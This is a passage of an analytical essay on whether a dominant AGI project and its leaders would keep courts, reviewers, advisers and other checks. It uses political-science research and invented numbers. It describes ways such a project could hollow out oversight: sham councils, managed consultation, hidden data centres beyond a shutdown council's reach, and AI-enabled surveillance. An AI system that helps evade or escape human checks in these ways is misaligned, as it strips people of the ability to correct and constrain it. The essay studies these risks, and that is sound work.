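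Ikenberry (2005) writes in *Power and liberal order* that "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal" in Europe. The United States gave up even less freedom in East Asia, where it mostly made separate agreements with individual countries. The comparison is useful because the same state made both choices in the same period. In Europe it wanted to unite the continent, support centrist governments and build a barrier to communism, and it could not do these things by force alone. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it had less reason to limit itself. Geography also mattered, because Europe had several countries of roughly equal size that could form a joint alliance and East Asia did not. Even so, the United States accepted tighter limits where it needed more from its partners. A dominant AI project would need less from anyone than the United States needed from Japan,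 so it would have even less reason to accept limits.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth go further in their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*, arguing that the United States had so large a lead that the usual constraints on a great power barely affected its security policy. Other states, they say, could not form an alliance strong enough to oppose it. When it broke the rules in one area, it lost little cooperation in others, because governments judge a partner's reliability issue by issue. Ikenberry answers that countries too weak to balance against the United States can still obstruct it. During the occupation of Iraq, for instance, the United States could not bring its main NATO partners into the conflict and had to bargain for troops country by country.

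American conduct in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Brooks and Wohlforth. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, and left a year later. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on almost all its trading partners, including close allies, despite its commitments under world trade rules. Retaliation did restrain it. China raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and in May the two countries sharply cut their tariffs on each other. The European Union, which depends on the United States for much of its defence, accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports that July without retaliating. Ikenberry could still be right that such behaviour leaves a leading state worse off in the long run, as partners gradually stop cooperating. But that harm would arrive slowly, and the leaders responsible may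 have left office by then.

His argument also depends on the leading state expecting to decline. He holds that a larger lead makes self-restraint easier, because the state is better able to give up gains now for gains later. But it has a reason to do so only if it expects to be weaker later. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might expect its lead to last indefinitely, and it would then lack that reason.

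### What to offer countries outside the project

MacAskill's note for Forethought applies similar reasoning to governments left out of the first AGI project. If they expected the project to become a world government, they might steal its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. He therefore recommends giving them major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. He would still be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

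An example with invented numbers shows how credible these offers have to be. Suppose a country expects to lose 200 if the project becomes dominant. It could launch a strike that has an even chance of stopping the project, but it would lose 60 by doing so. The strike would avert a loss of 100 on average, so the country attacks. Now suppose the project promises benefits and assurances that would cut the loss from its dominance to 100. If the country fully believes the promise, a strike would avert only 50 on average, and it holds back. If it thinks the project is as likely to break the promise as keep it, it expects to lose 150. A strike would then avert 75 on average, so it still attacks. In this example, the country must be more than 80% sure of the promise for holding back to be the better choice. Whether a future hegemon could make anyone that confident is hard to say.

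The project has a strong selfish reason to make the offer while others can still hurt it. Once its defences have cut the chance of a successful strike to 10%, a strike is worth at most 20 and the country holds back even if the project promises nothing, so the assurances would no longer make the project safer.

The benefits might last longer than the assurances because the benefits could be very cheap. If automation made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. A project that cared even slightly about being liked, or wanted to avoid minor trouble, might keep paying that much. Respecting another country's sovereignty could be a much bigger sacrifice, since the project would have to accept decisions it disliked, perhaps including a decision to build a rival AI.

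Money alone would also bring a limited kind of acceptance. Levi doubts that a government can become legitimate just by supplying goods and services. People may cooperate in exchange for them, but they will still want free-riders punished. Trust also depends on expectations. She cites research in which badly served rural populations often trusted their government more than people with relatively decent services did. Countries that received a fortune from the project might therefore still resent it if they thought they deserved a larger share, or if they had no say in what a fair share was.

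### Being popular without accepting limits

The view assumes that a ruler has to earn acceptance by governing within limits. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) describes rulers who gain it by managing what people know, including Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Vladimir Putin in Russia. These rulers use violence sparingly and try to convince the public that they are competent, whether or not they are.

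In Guriev and Treisman's model, a small elite knows whether the leader is competent. Everyone else has to judge from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite say in independent media. If enough people decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, bribes for the elite, censorship or the police, but all of that money comes out of public living standards, and people notice when those fall.

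The model has two stable outcomes, one in which the leader buys off the elite and one in which he censors them. When both are possible, buying them off gives him a better chance of survival. He uses force against the public only when everything else has failed, because violence suggests that he is incompetent. This agrees with the view that accepted power takes less to maintain than forced power, but here the leader gains acceptance without giving up any power. The result holds only if force is not too cost-effective.

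Such leaders often keep institutions that look like checks. Lee detained four newspaper executives in 1971 and drew heavy criticism. He later controlled the press through loyal shareholders, so the newspapers' own boards did the censoring. Elections carry little risk for a leader whom most people sincerely support, and winning them discourages the opposition. Putin has let an independent company publish polls of his popularity, which makes good results more believable. A former Kremlin official, Aleksei Chesnakov, told Treisman that polls in a country with a controlled press measure only how well the control works.

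Deception has limits, however. In the model, incompetent leaders survive only if economic shocks are not too large, and people react badly when they discover someone is managing their information. Guriev and Treisman cite research showing that Chinese internet users who noticed censorship searched harder for the censored topic and thought worse of the government. They also expect economic development to make this kind of rule harder, because a bigger educated elite costs more to bribe or censor.

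### If AI makes force and consent cheaper

AI could remove some of these limits by making policing cheaper. Suppose a project governs ten million people, and real hearings and consultation would raise the share who obey willingly from 60% to 90%. The project would then have three million fewer people to police. If policing costs 1,000 a year for each of them, consultation saves 3 billion, which easily justifies spending 500 million on it. If automated surveillance cuts that cost to 10, consultation saves only 30 million, far less than the 500 million spent.

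These figures are invented, and AI could also make consultation cheaper. It could interview every citizen, answer every complaint and explain every decision in each person's own language. If that cut the cost from 500 million to 5 million, consultation would pay for itself again. But leaders who really consult people must sometimes accept an answer they don't want, which is a bigger drawback than the expense. Cheaper interviews don't reduce that drawback, and it grows as leaders become able to do more.

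In Guriev and Treisman's model, propaganda works because faking competence is expensive. Some incompetent leaders decide not to pay for it, so a convincing performance is weak evidence that a leader is competent. If AI made convincing propaganda almost free, every leader would produce it, and sensible people would learn nothing from it. They would have to rely on their living standards and on sources that the project could not fake, so a project that wanted to be believed might have to let independent auditors and pollsters work freely. This conclusion follows from the model, though Guriev and Treisman don't draw it themselves, and it assumes that people reason carefully about what they hear. An AI companion that someone has trusted for years might persuade them without relying on such reasoning.

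The project would be most likely to keep procedures that save it trouble and barely restrict its leaders. Clear rules, explanations, and appeals against mistakes by officials or automated systems all reduce resistance without limiting the leaders' own plans. The right to sue local officials did this for the Chinese government. The project would also keep honest opinion surveys, because even a ruler who intends to manipulate the public needs to know what it thinks. Generous payments might continue because the project could so easily afford them. Assurances to other countries would be safe only while those countries could do serious damage.

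Procedures that could overrule the leaders would probably come to exist only for show. A council might keep meeting but vote only on matters the project didn't care about, and a court might hear every kind of case except those against the leaders. The project could consult the public about a decision it had already made, or spend months shaping opinion before holding an honest vote. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when this had happened. For example, a popular leader can win fair elections for decades, and nobody can be sure the elections are binding until the leader loses one.

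## The view that leaders need protection from their own mistakes and successors

Leaders who need nobody's help or approval can still make terrible mistakes. They can also die, or lose their place to a colleague who wants to undo their work. On this view, a dominant project would keep honest reviewers because its leaders want to get things right, and would limit the powers of whoever is in charge because someone else will one day hold those powers.

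### Why a bigger lead makes mistakes more costly

A stronger project gains less from other people's support, but it may gain more from avoiding errors. Suppose that each year rivals have a 10% chance of ending a project, and its own blunders have a 1% chance. The project lasts about nine years on average, and a review board that halves the risk of blunders adds only about five months. Once the rivals are gone, the project lasts 100 years on average, and the same board adds another 100.

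These figures are invented, and they assume leaders who care about the distant future as much as the present. Leaders who discount the future at 5% a year gain much less from the board. It raises the value of holding power by about 9% for them when there are no rivals, and by 3% when there are. Leaders without rivals therefore still have a reason to keep the board, but only if the freedom they give up is worth less than 9% of the value of holding power without it.

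Rivals also show leaders what they are doing wrong. When Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, he could see how far China had fallen behind its neighbours. If one project ran the world economy, nobody could make such a comparison unless the project deliberately let some places do things differently.

A dominant project's mistakes might also last longer than a country's. A country with bad policies usually falls behind other countries, and a new leader eventually changes them. A dominant project might write a flawed principle into its AI, use that AI to build every later system, and have no competitor whose success would reveal the flaw. By the time anyone noticed, the AI might be enforcing the principle against the people who wanted to change it.

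### What happens when leaders die unexpectedly

It is hard to measure how much a leader's judgement matters to an economy, because the economy also affects whether leaders stay in power. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes sharply afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause.

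Jones and Olken collected data on 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may well be a response to events. They had enough data on 57 of the others. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The variance of these changes was about 31% higher than normal. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years too early, they found nothing unusual.

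A leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to yearly economic growth. For autocrats the estimate is 2.1 points, enough to make an economy about 50% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise be. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

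This is good evidence that unconstrained leaders vary more, but it doesn't show that they do worse on average. Growth rose by 0.4 points after an autocrat died and fell by 0.5 points after a democratic leader died, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some autocrats were disastrous, such as Samora Machel, under whom Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year. After his death it grew by 2.4%. But others did well, and their deaths made things worse. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) also warns against reading much into single cases, because few individual leaders made a statistically significant difference to growth.

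Greater variation in the quality of decisions is bad for leaders who have already won, because they have little left to gain from an unusually good decision and could lose everything from an unusually bad one. But this argument will persuade them only if they admit that they might be one of the bad leaders, and having just outcompeted the whole world gives them an obvious reason to think they aren't.

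### A famine that officials reported as a record harvest

China's Great Leap Forward shows how a leader's mistake can persist because telling him about it is dangerous. In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to industrialise the country within a few years. The party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farmers to construction sites and backyard steel furnaces. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, when the true figure was about 200 million.

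The state took its share of the grain on the basis of these reports, so the more a village exaggerated, the less food it kept. For example, if a village grew 100 tonnes, reported 200 and owed 30% of its harvest, it had to hand over 60 tonnes, which left it 40 to eat instead of 70.

Mao did hear some of the truth, and in early 1959 he began to rein in the campaign. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the exaggerated reports and the waste. Mao circulated the letter among the party's leaders, denounced Peng and replaced him. The party then turned on other officials it suspected of similar views. Harvests fell in 1959 and again in 1960, but the state took more grain in 1959 than it had the year before, and it kept exporting grain. Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 45 million.

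Better information would probably have saved many lives, and an independent statistical office could have supplied it without taking any power from Mao. But when Peng's letter offered the sort of advice that a leader is supposed to find useful, Mao treated it as a challenge to his position.

The famine hurt Mao much less than it hurt the country. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that it "nearly cost Mao his political preeminence". He withdrew from daily management of the economy, but in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution and brought down Liu Shaoqi, who had blamed the disaster mainly on human error. Mao was still in charge when he died ten years later. The self-interested case for review counts only harm that the leaders suffer or care about. A project whose AI did all the work might lose even less from a famine than Mao did, since it wouldn't need the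 people who were starving.

### Why rulers pick worse advisers

Egorov and Sonin built a mathematical model to explain why rational dictators surround themselves with people who can't warn them. In the model, a ruler faces a challenger and doesn't know whether his own position is vulnerable. He can take a costly precaution that is certain to keep him in power, or he can skip it and fall if he is vulnerable. He appoints an adviser to tell him which to do. The adviser correctly judges whether the ruler is vulnerable with probability θ, which ranges from one half, no better than guessing, to 1.

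An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect a wage, w. He can also say that all is well and hope that the ruler falls, in which case the challenger pays him a reward, R. But he may have misread the situation. If the ruler survives and learns of the lie, he imposes a punishment, π. Writing q for the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, the adviser lies only if the reward is greater than

R* = w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

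A more competent adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward, because he is surer that the danger is real and so less afraid of punishment.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, the wage is 10, and the punishment lowers the adviser's payoff by 50. The rewards on offer follow an exponential distribution with an average of 50, so small offers are more common than large ones.

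| Adviser's accuracy | His confidence that a danger he sees is real | Smallest reward that would tempt him | Ruler's chance of losing power | How often the ruler takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 170 | 8.4% | 43% |
| 75% | 43% | 90 | 7.5% | 29% |
| 90% | 69% | 37 | 10.6% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 16.4% | 4% |

An adviser with perfect judgment is the most dangerous kind, because he will betray the ruler for any offer above his wage. The ruler is safest with an adviser who is right only 75% of the time, but he then takes many precautions he doesn't need. If losing power would merely be unpleasant, he may choose an adviser who is right 90% of the time and take fewer needless precautions, but he will prefer the 75% adviser if losing power would mean execution. Egorov and Sonin prove that, in general, a ruler chooses less competent advisers when he has more to lose.

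Repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who kills a defeated opponent is less likely to face a challenge in the next period, but he gains a reputation for killing opponents, so whoever defeats him will kill him too. Because he now has more to lose, he picks advisers who are more loyal and know less. He also has no reason to stop killing, since he can't recover his reputation. The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner kills the loser. Under some conditions it has another in which nobody does, and rulers can then choose better-informed advisers because they would survive defeat. Some real leaders have survived losing power. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of the 54 leaders held the office more than once.

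The bad advice then affects decisions that have nothing to do with a challenger. According to Egorov and Sonin, Vladimir Putin increasingly relied on old personal connections, gave high-level posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine ignored experts who didn't fully support the war. The people he favored could harm him without betraying him, just by being unable or unwilling to tell him that the war would go badly.

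Review can serve a project's leaders, but it also exposes them to a risk, even when it is only advisory and they can ignore the advice. To find the project's errors, reviewers have to learn where it is weak, and they could use that knowledge against its leaders. For example, a security team that can tell the chief executive how someone might steal control of the AI would know how to do so itself.

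It is unclear whether dominance would help. The formula implies that a secure ruler can trust good advisers, although Egorov and Sonin don't apply it to AI. If the ruler in the example were vulnerable only one time in a hundred, the 90% adviser would want 670 to betray him, and hardly anyone would offer that much. Leaders with no enemies might therefore welcome the best critics they could find. But a dominant project that removed its outside enemies could still have ambitious people inside, and its leaders would have far more to lose than any dictator has had, so they might trust almost nobody.

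Having two advisers can soften the trade-off. In that version of the model, neither gains by lying unless the other lies too, so each demands a larger reward for lying and the ruler can appoint more competent people. AI reviewers with nothing to gain from a change of leader might be safer still. Even with two advisers, though, a ruler with more to lose settles for less competence.

### Courts as insurance for politicians

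The other benefit is protection from whoever takes over. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg (2002) uses this benefit to explain why politicians create courts that can overrule them. Parties writing a constitution don't know who will win the next election, and a strong court that would frustrate them in office would also protect them if they lost. They choose one when the chance of losing, multiplied by the harm they would then suffer, exceeds the burden of putting up with judges.

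For example, a party might expect its opponents, if they win, to do it 50 units of harm that a court could prevent. If the party has a 40% chance of losing, the court's protection is worth 20 units to it, and it will accept judges who do it 10 units of harm by blocking its policies. If its chance of losing is only 10%, the protection is worth 5 units, less than the harm from blocked policies, and the party would rather not have the court.

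French history fits this well. Charles de Gaulle was confident of winning elections when his government wrote the constitution of 1958. That constitution created a constitutional council that could review laws only before they took effect, and only at the request of a few senior officials. In 1974 Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, let groups of opposition deputies bring cases too, and they soon did so often.

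Ginsburg also compared constitutional courts in 18 formerly communist countries. He measured the largest party's dominance by the gap between its share of seats and the runner-up's. Where the gap was wide, courts tended to be smaller, judges served shorter terms and citizens had less access to the courts. Of the three results, only the one for size was statistically significant, but an index combining all three features was also significant. The sample is small, and for many of the countries he had to use an election held after the constitution was written, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

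Ginsburg's finding bears on the view that leaders accept limits to win support. If that were the main reason for strong courts, dominant parties would need them most, since smaller parties have most to fear from a dominant one. Ginsburg found instead that parties that expected to stay in power kept their freedom of action, and he concludes that "Autocrats have no need for judicial review."

That may be too strong, because autocrats do lose power, and often suffer more for it than democratic politicians. Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that insurance should therefore matter more to them. Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, tested the idea on autocracies between 1960 and 2010. Davis estimated each regime's risk of collapse from the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crises, and compared it with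 how independent the courts were in practice. Regimes at greater risk had more independent courts, but the effect was small. One extra unit of estimated risk added 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single-party regimes had more independent courts than other autocracies, and regimes built around one person had less independent ones.

Fear of losing power can also have the opposite effect. In 1993, when Boris Yeltsin was fighting the Russian parliament for control of the country, he suspended the constitutional court after it condemned his actions. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, weak leaders need obedient judges more than strong leaders do, because they can use the judges against their opponents. *The Political Economy of Judicial Independence Under Authoritarianism* finds that courts are more independent in autocracies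 with more electoral competition, but less independent in those with a higher risk of a coup. A court gives a leader little protection against someone who takes power by force, since the new ruler is unlikely to keep the judges. The distinction between these two threats may explain some of the conflicting evidence.

### Leaders who expect to stay for ever

The leaders of a dominant project would be in a more extreme version of de Gaulle's position. They would expect no election and no foreign conqueror, so they would have no use for insurance against outsiders. They would still face dangers from inside the project, each of which would give them a different reason to want protection.

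Leaders will probably die eventually, although advanced AI might postpone this for a long time. Mao died in September 1976 as the unchallenged ruler of China. His successors arrested his widow within a month, and Deng later reversed most of Mao's economic policies. Leaders who care about their families or their life's work have a reason to limit what the next leader can do. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin (2024) explain why few dictators manage it. Having no successor makes the regime unstable, but a designated successor with real power is a threat to the dictator. Egorov and Sonin think ruling parties that regularly replace their leaders have handled the problem best, as in Mexico for most of the twentieth century.

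Founders could also instruct the project's AI to protect their families and continue their policies after they die, an option no earlier ruler had. If they trusted the AI to do this, they wouldn't need to rely on judges or a party, or give anyone a veto while they were alive. The prospect of death is therefore a weaker reason to accept checks than it first appears.

The risk of quarrels among the leaders is a more promising reason for them to keep checks. Suppose five people run a project as equals, and they expect that one of them will lose a power struggle and suffer 1,000 units of harm. Each has a one in five chance of being the loser, so a rule that prevents this harm is worth 200 to each of them. If the rule takes away freedom that each values at 100, they will all agree to it. But if one of them pulls ahead and thinks his own risk has fallen to 1%, the rule is worth only 10 to him and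 he will want to get rid of it.

The Soviet leadership reached an arrangement like this after Stalin. His heirs shot the security chief Lavrentiy Beria in 1953, but then stopped killing one another. When Vyacheslav Molotov and others failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. Khrushchev received a pension after another group removed him in 1964. No court enforced this arrangement, but every member of the leadership had lived through Stalin's purges, and none could be sure of winning the next struggle.

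The last danger is that a subordinate takes over by force. To prevent this, leaders would want safeguards that don't depend on anyone respecting the law, such as a rule that nobody can change the AI's instructions alone. This would protect a chief executive from an ambitious head of security, but it would also stop the chief executive from acting alone. Leaders could exempt themselves, but then anyone who stole a leader's credentials, or forced the leader to use them, would control the AI. Some leaders might decide that a rule binding them too is safer, especially if they know how often guards have overthrown their own rulers.

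Leaders may refuse a limit that would benefit them because they fear it will lead to further limits. Egorov and Sonin's survey describes this as a slippery slope. A dictator might gain by sharing a little power, but the people he shares it with could use it to take more. Similarly, the leaders of a project might refuse to give its safety committee a veto over new models, even if the veto would serve them well, because they fear the committee would demand a say in appointments next.

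### Binding a later self

Leaders might also need protection from how power could change them. Some people who worry about a dominant AGI project argue that power corrupts mainly by removing social pressure. Most of us behave decently partly because we depend on others who notice when we don't. Friends object, colleagues stop cooperating, and customers go elsewhere. Over time this pressure affects what we want as well as what we do. Someone who no longer depends on anybody is free of it, and may drift towards selfish or cruel aims without noticing. On this account, good intentions at the start are little protection. A project with great power would also attract people who want to control it, and its founders would have strong incentives not to think about how they might abuse it.

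The account is plausible but hard to test. If autocrats got steadily worse, growth should improve more after the death of one who had ruled for a long time, but Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted how growth changed. Growth is only a rough guide to a leader's motives, though, and a ruler can become crueller while the economy does well. Perhaps some people would stay kind with absolute power for centuries, but nobody knows how to identify them beforehand.

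If a project's founders want to cure diseases and end poverty, and accept that power may change them, then limiting what they can do later would serve their own aims. A founder who saw a 20% chance of such a change might give up a lot to guard against it. But most people rate their own character highly, and founders who have already trusted themselves with a project this dangerous are unlikely to put the chance that high. They may more readily believe that power would change the others, so each might support limits on the whole group.

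China tried something similar after Mao. Mao had purged Deng twice, and many of Deng's colleagues had suffered as badly. In 1980 Deng criticised the concentration of so much power in one person, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive terms. The limit didn't cover the leadership of the party or the army, and Deng himself held great power without ever being president. Still, two presidents stepped down after serving two terms each. In 2018, under Xi Jinping, the legislature abolished the limit with only two votes against.

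Governments have also weakened courts in countries with competitive elections. Hungary's constitutional court was one of Ginsburg's examples of a powerful court created when no party was sure of winning. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how politicians changed the court's membership and powers after it had repeatedly constrained the government. Poland's government brought its own constitutional tribunal under political control from 2015, partly by changing how judges were appointed and refusing to publish rulings. The politicians who created these courts had wanted protection in case they lost power, but a later government removed that protection when the court constrained it.

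A leader would later be tempted to remove the check too, and whether they do depends on what it protects. Even cruel leaders want their plans to work, so they may keep a reviewer who catches errors. But a check on motives protects the leader's original aims, so a leader who has abandoned those aims, and therefore most needs the check, has the least reason to keep it. For example, someone who founded a project to help everyone but now wants to be worshipped will see a committee that upholds the original purpose as an obstacle.

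The founders could try to make the limits impossible to remove, for instance by building AI that refuses to serve anyone who departs from the original principles. That might stop a corrupted leader, but it would also stop a wise one from correcting a mistake in those principles. If the founders left a way to make corrections, a corrupted leader could use it too. Requiring independent people to consent to any change would allow corrections while making abuse harder. But those people would need enough power to refuse a dominant leader and survive, and the founders would have to grant them that power while still willing to do so.

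## The view that restraint ends when others are no longer needed

Sceptics agree that leaders accept limits to win support, acceptance or a good name. But they argue that all these motives depend on needing other people, and would stop restraining a project once it could manage alone, even if its leaders became no crueller. Similarly, the ruler in Myerson's model has no reason to pay his captains once challengers become rare enough.

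In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had fed these animals because they pulled ploughs. People still keep horses, but mostly because they enjoy riding them, and an animal kept out of affection is less secure than one its owner needs to grow food.

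### What a project would pay for people's help

Mohseni turned this argument into a mathematical model of bargaining. The model divides the world's resources between a powerful population of AI systems and humanity. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party, so the model also describes a dominant project dealing with everyone else. In the simplest version, the project cares only about its own output, and four quantities determine whether both sides can gain from a deal.

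| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The project's independence: the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people's help | Between 0 and 1 |
| x̄ | The share of resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working | 0.05 |
| x_h | The share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI | 0.1 |
| γ | The cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the project could produce | 0 at first |

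AI makes resources more productive in people's hands, so they can live as well as before on a smaller share of the world's resources. If AI makes resources s times as productive, the share people need, x_h, is 1/s. In the example s is 10, so they need a tenth.

If the project keeps everything and does without people, it produces θ times its maximum. If it gives them a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x times its maximum. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

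θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In the example, a deal is possible only if θ is below 0.9. At 0.8, the project would give up as much as 20% of resources to keep people's help, and people need just over 10%. At 0.95, the project would give up at most 5%, about half of what they need.

On this model, whether a project has a selfish reason to treat people well depends on whether it needs them, regardless of how capable it is. An enormously powerful project would still have such a reason if it could not mine copper or repair its power stations without people, while a much weaker one would have none if its robots did everything. Sceptics who argue that power ends restraint are therefore slightly wrong on this model, because restraint ends with independence. Power and independence may well arrive together, but Mohseni assumes this and does not prove it.

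The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and would be wasted on tasks that people can do. That argument shows at most that people would still be useful. At θ = 0.95, their help is worth 5% of output but they need 10%, so a selfish project would choose to do without them.

A project can also give up some of its freedom in return for help. Suppose a council of partner governments wants a veto, and the project would find accepting it as harmful as losing 10% of its output. By the same reasoning, the project would agree only while the partners contributed more than that. A veto over minor matters would restrict the project less and might last longer, but it would also protect the partners from less.

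People's ability to threaten the project can partly replace their usefulness to it. If people can impose a loss γ when bargaining fails, the project will accept any share below 1 − θ + γ, as long as the share also keeps people working if the project needs them. A fully independent project has a θ of 1, so it will accept only shares below γ. To stay as well off as before, people in the example would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of the project's output.

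That figure is a fraction of output, so the same threat weakens as the project grows. If saboteurs can destroy 20 units of a project's output when it produces 100, the threat amounts to 20% of output and protects people. If output rises to 1,000 and the saboteurs can still destroy only 20 units, the threat falls to 2%, which illustrates the power shift problem. But growth might also reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If s rose from 10 to 100 over the same period, that share would be only 1%, and a 2% threat would still be enough.

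While a project needs other people, hurting them also hurts the project. Once it no longer needs them, it would also want to remove their ability to retaliate, because it would be better off without that threat. A council that can shut down the project's data centres might therefore give the project's leaders a reason to behave well, but also a reason to build data centres that the council doesn't know about.

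### Why people may get less than the project could afford

Even when a deal that benefits both sides is possible, people may not get it. At θ = 0.8, the project could give people 20% of resources without ending up worse off. But suppose it can dictate terms, and people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks broke down. It would then give them only the 5% that keeps them working, which leaves them with about 62% of their pre-AI welfare on the model's scale. They accept because refusing would leave them with 50%.

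Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but the actual bargain left both better off in only 37%. The gap came from the stronger side's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each result is.

People also compete with one another. If several identical groups can supply what the project needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had with no deal, however badly the project needs the supply. Suppliers have leverage only if the project can't replace them, perhaps because they act together. If five governments each make the same chip, they gain little from the project's need for chips unless all five refuse to sell.

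Even then the benefit may go to very few. In one of Mohseni's simulations, an elite of 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the stronger party cares nothing for it. Everyone else becomes worse off at a much lower θ unless the stronger party cares a great deal about them. Most of this gap follows from assuming that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and loses more in a conflict. Both assumptions are reasonable for people who own no chip factories, but the simulation can't confirm them.

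### Oil wealth and the free press

Leaders who don't need anyone's approval might still want scrutiny, because it exposes theft and incompetence among their subordinates. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) asked whether dictators also give up this benefit when they need it less.

In their model, a free press helps a dictator by revealing which officials are doing a bad job, which gives officials a reason to do better. But the public learns the same facts and may turn against him. How much he needs good officials depends on where his money comes from. A ruler who relies on taxes needs a productive economy, and therefore competent people to run the courts and build the roads, while a ruler with large oil fields has income even if most of his officials are incompetent.

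Suppose a free press raises a ruler's tax revenue from 40 to 50 but creates a 5% chance that he loses everything. If taxes are his only income, he can expect 47.5 with a free press and 40 without one, so he allows it. If he also has 300 from oil, he can expect 332.5 with a free press and 340 without one, so he censors it. He does this because the oil gives him more to lose, even though a free press would improve his officials just as much in both cases.

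This is a problem for the argument that leaders would keep reviewers to catch mistakes. If the leaders' power grows tenfold while a reviewer's usefulness stays the same, the reviewer may no longer be worth the risk. The check will survive only if its value to the leaders grows along with what they could lose by keeping it.

Egorov and colleagues tested the theory on panel data, comparing each country with itself at different times, so lasting differences in religion, culture or colonial history can't explain the result. They also adjusted for income, democracy, country size and government size. The press was less free where there was more oil, and the relationship was especially strong outside democracies. The Soviet Union fits the pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship after the oil price collapsed in the mid-1980s, though he had other reasons too.

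The study supports the sceptics, but it doesn't show that oil-rich governments censor more because they have less need for good officials. Oil money also pays for police and lets a government keep taxes low, and either could make censorship easier. A dominant project would also differ somewhat from an oil state. An oil ruler can hire foreign companies that know how to run the wells, while the project's income would come from AI systems that its own leaders had to keep working. They would want to know at once if those systems were failing, but they could learn this from private monitoring that only they could see, and wouldn't need newspapers.

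### Governments that live on AI profits

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to ordinary governments. Political scientists call a country that lives on oil or other outside income a rentier state. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore most other people because it doesn't need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to turn many more governments into something like this. If machines do most of the work, governments will tax AI profits instead of wages and have less reason to educate citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them.

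Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. If half the workforce stops working in protest, it loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If taxes on work supply only 5% of its revenue, the same protest costs it 2.5%, and it might not notice the loss for some time.

The police and the army also connect a government to its people. A government that mistreats the population will sooner or later mistreat its soldiers' families, but automated forces have no families. They could also detect a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue under such a government and public services might even improve. Crime could fall, and officials could become more honest. People would have lost their influence without any obvious reason to complain.

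Kulveit and colleagues argue that the natural remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, would protect people from poverty but might make the political problem worse. A government that no longer depended on its citizens could threaten to cut off the payments they live on if they became difficult.

Norway is a counterexample to the idea that resource wealth destroys accountability. It was a firmly established democracy when prospectors found a large oil field there in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a fall in the government's need for its citizens' money. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and defend its borders, whereas the sceptics are worried about a government that loses nearly all of its dependence on the public.

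Timing is another weakness in the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. People who saw their wages falling might interrupt it. They could still vote, and for a while the economy would still need many of them. The faster AI became able to replace them, the less time they would have to act. If one project automated a country's whole economy within a year or two, voters might get only one election to respond.

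### Four ways to make a promise costly

A project could try to avoid this by binding itself while others still had leverage, and it would have a selfish reason to do so. In a two-stage version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the project before it becomes independent, and they do so if they expect to be worse off later, even when continuing could have benefited both them and the project.

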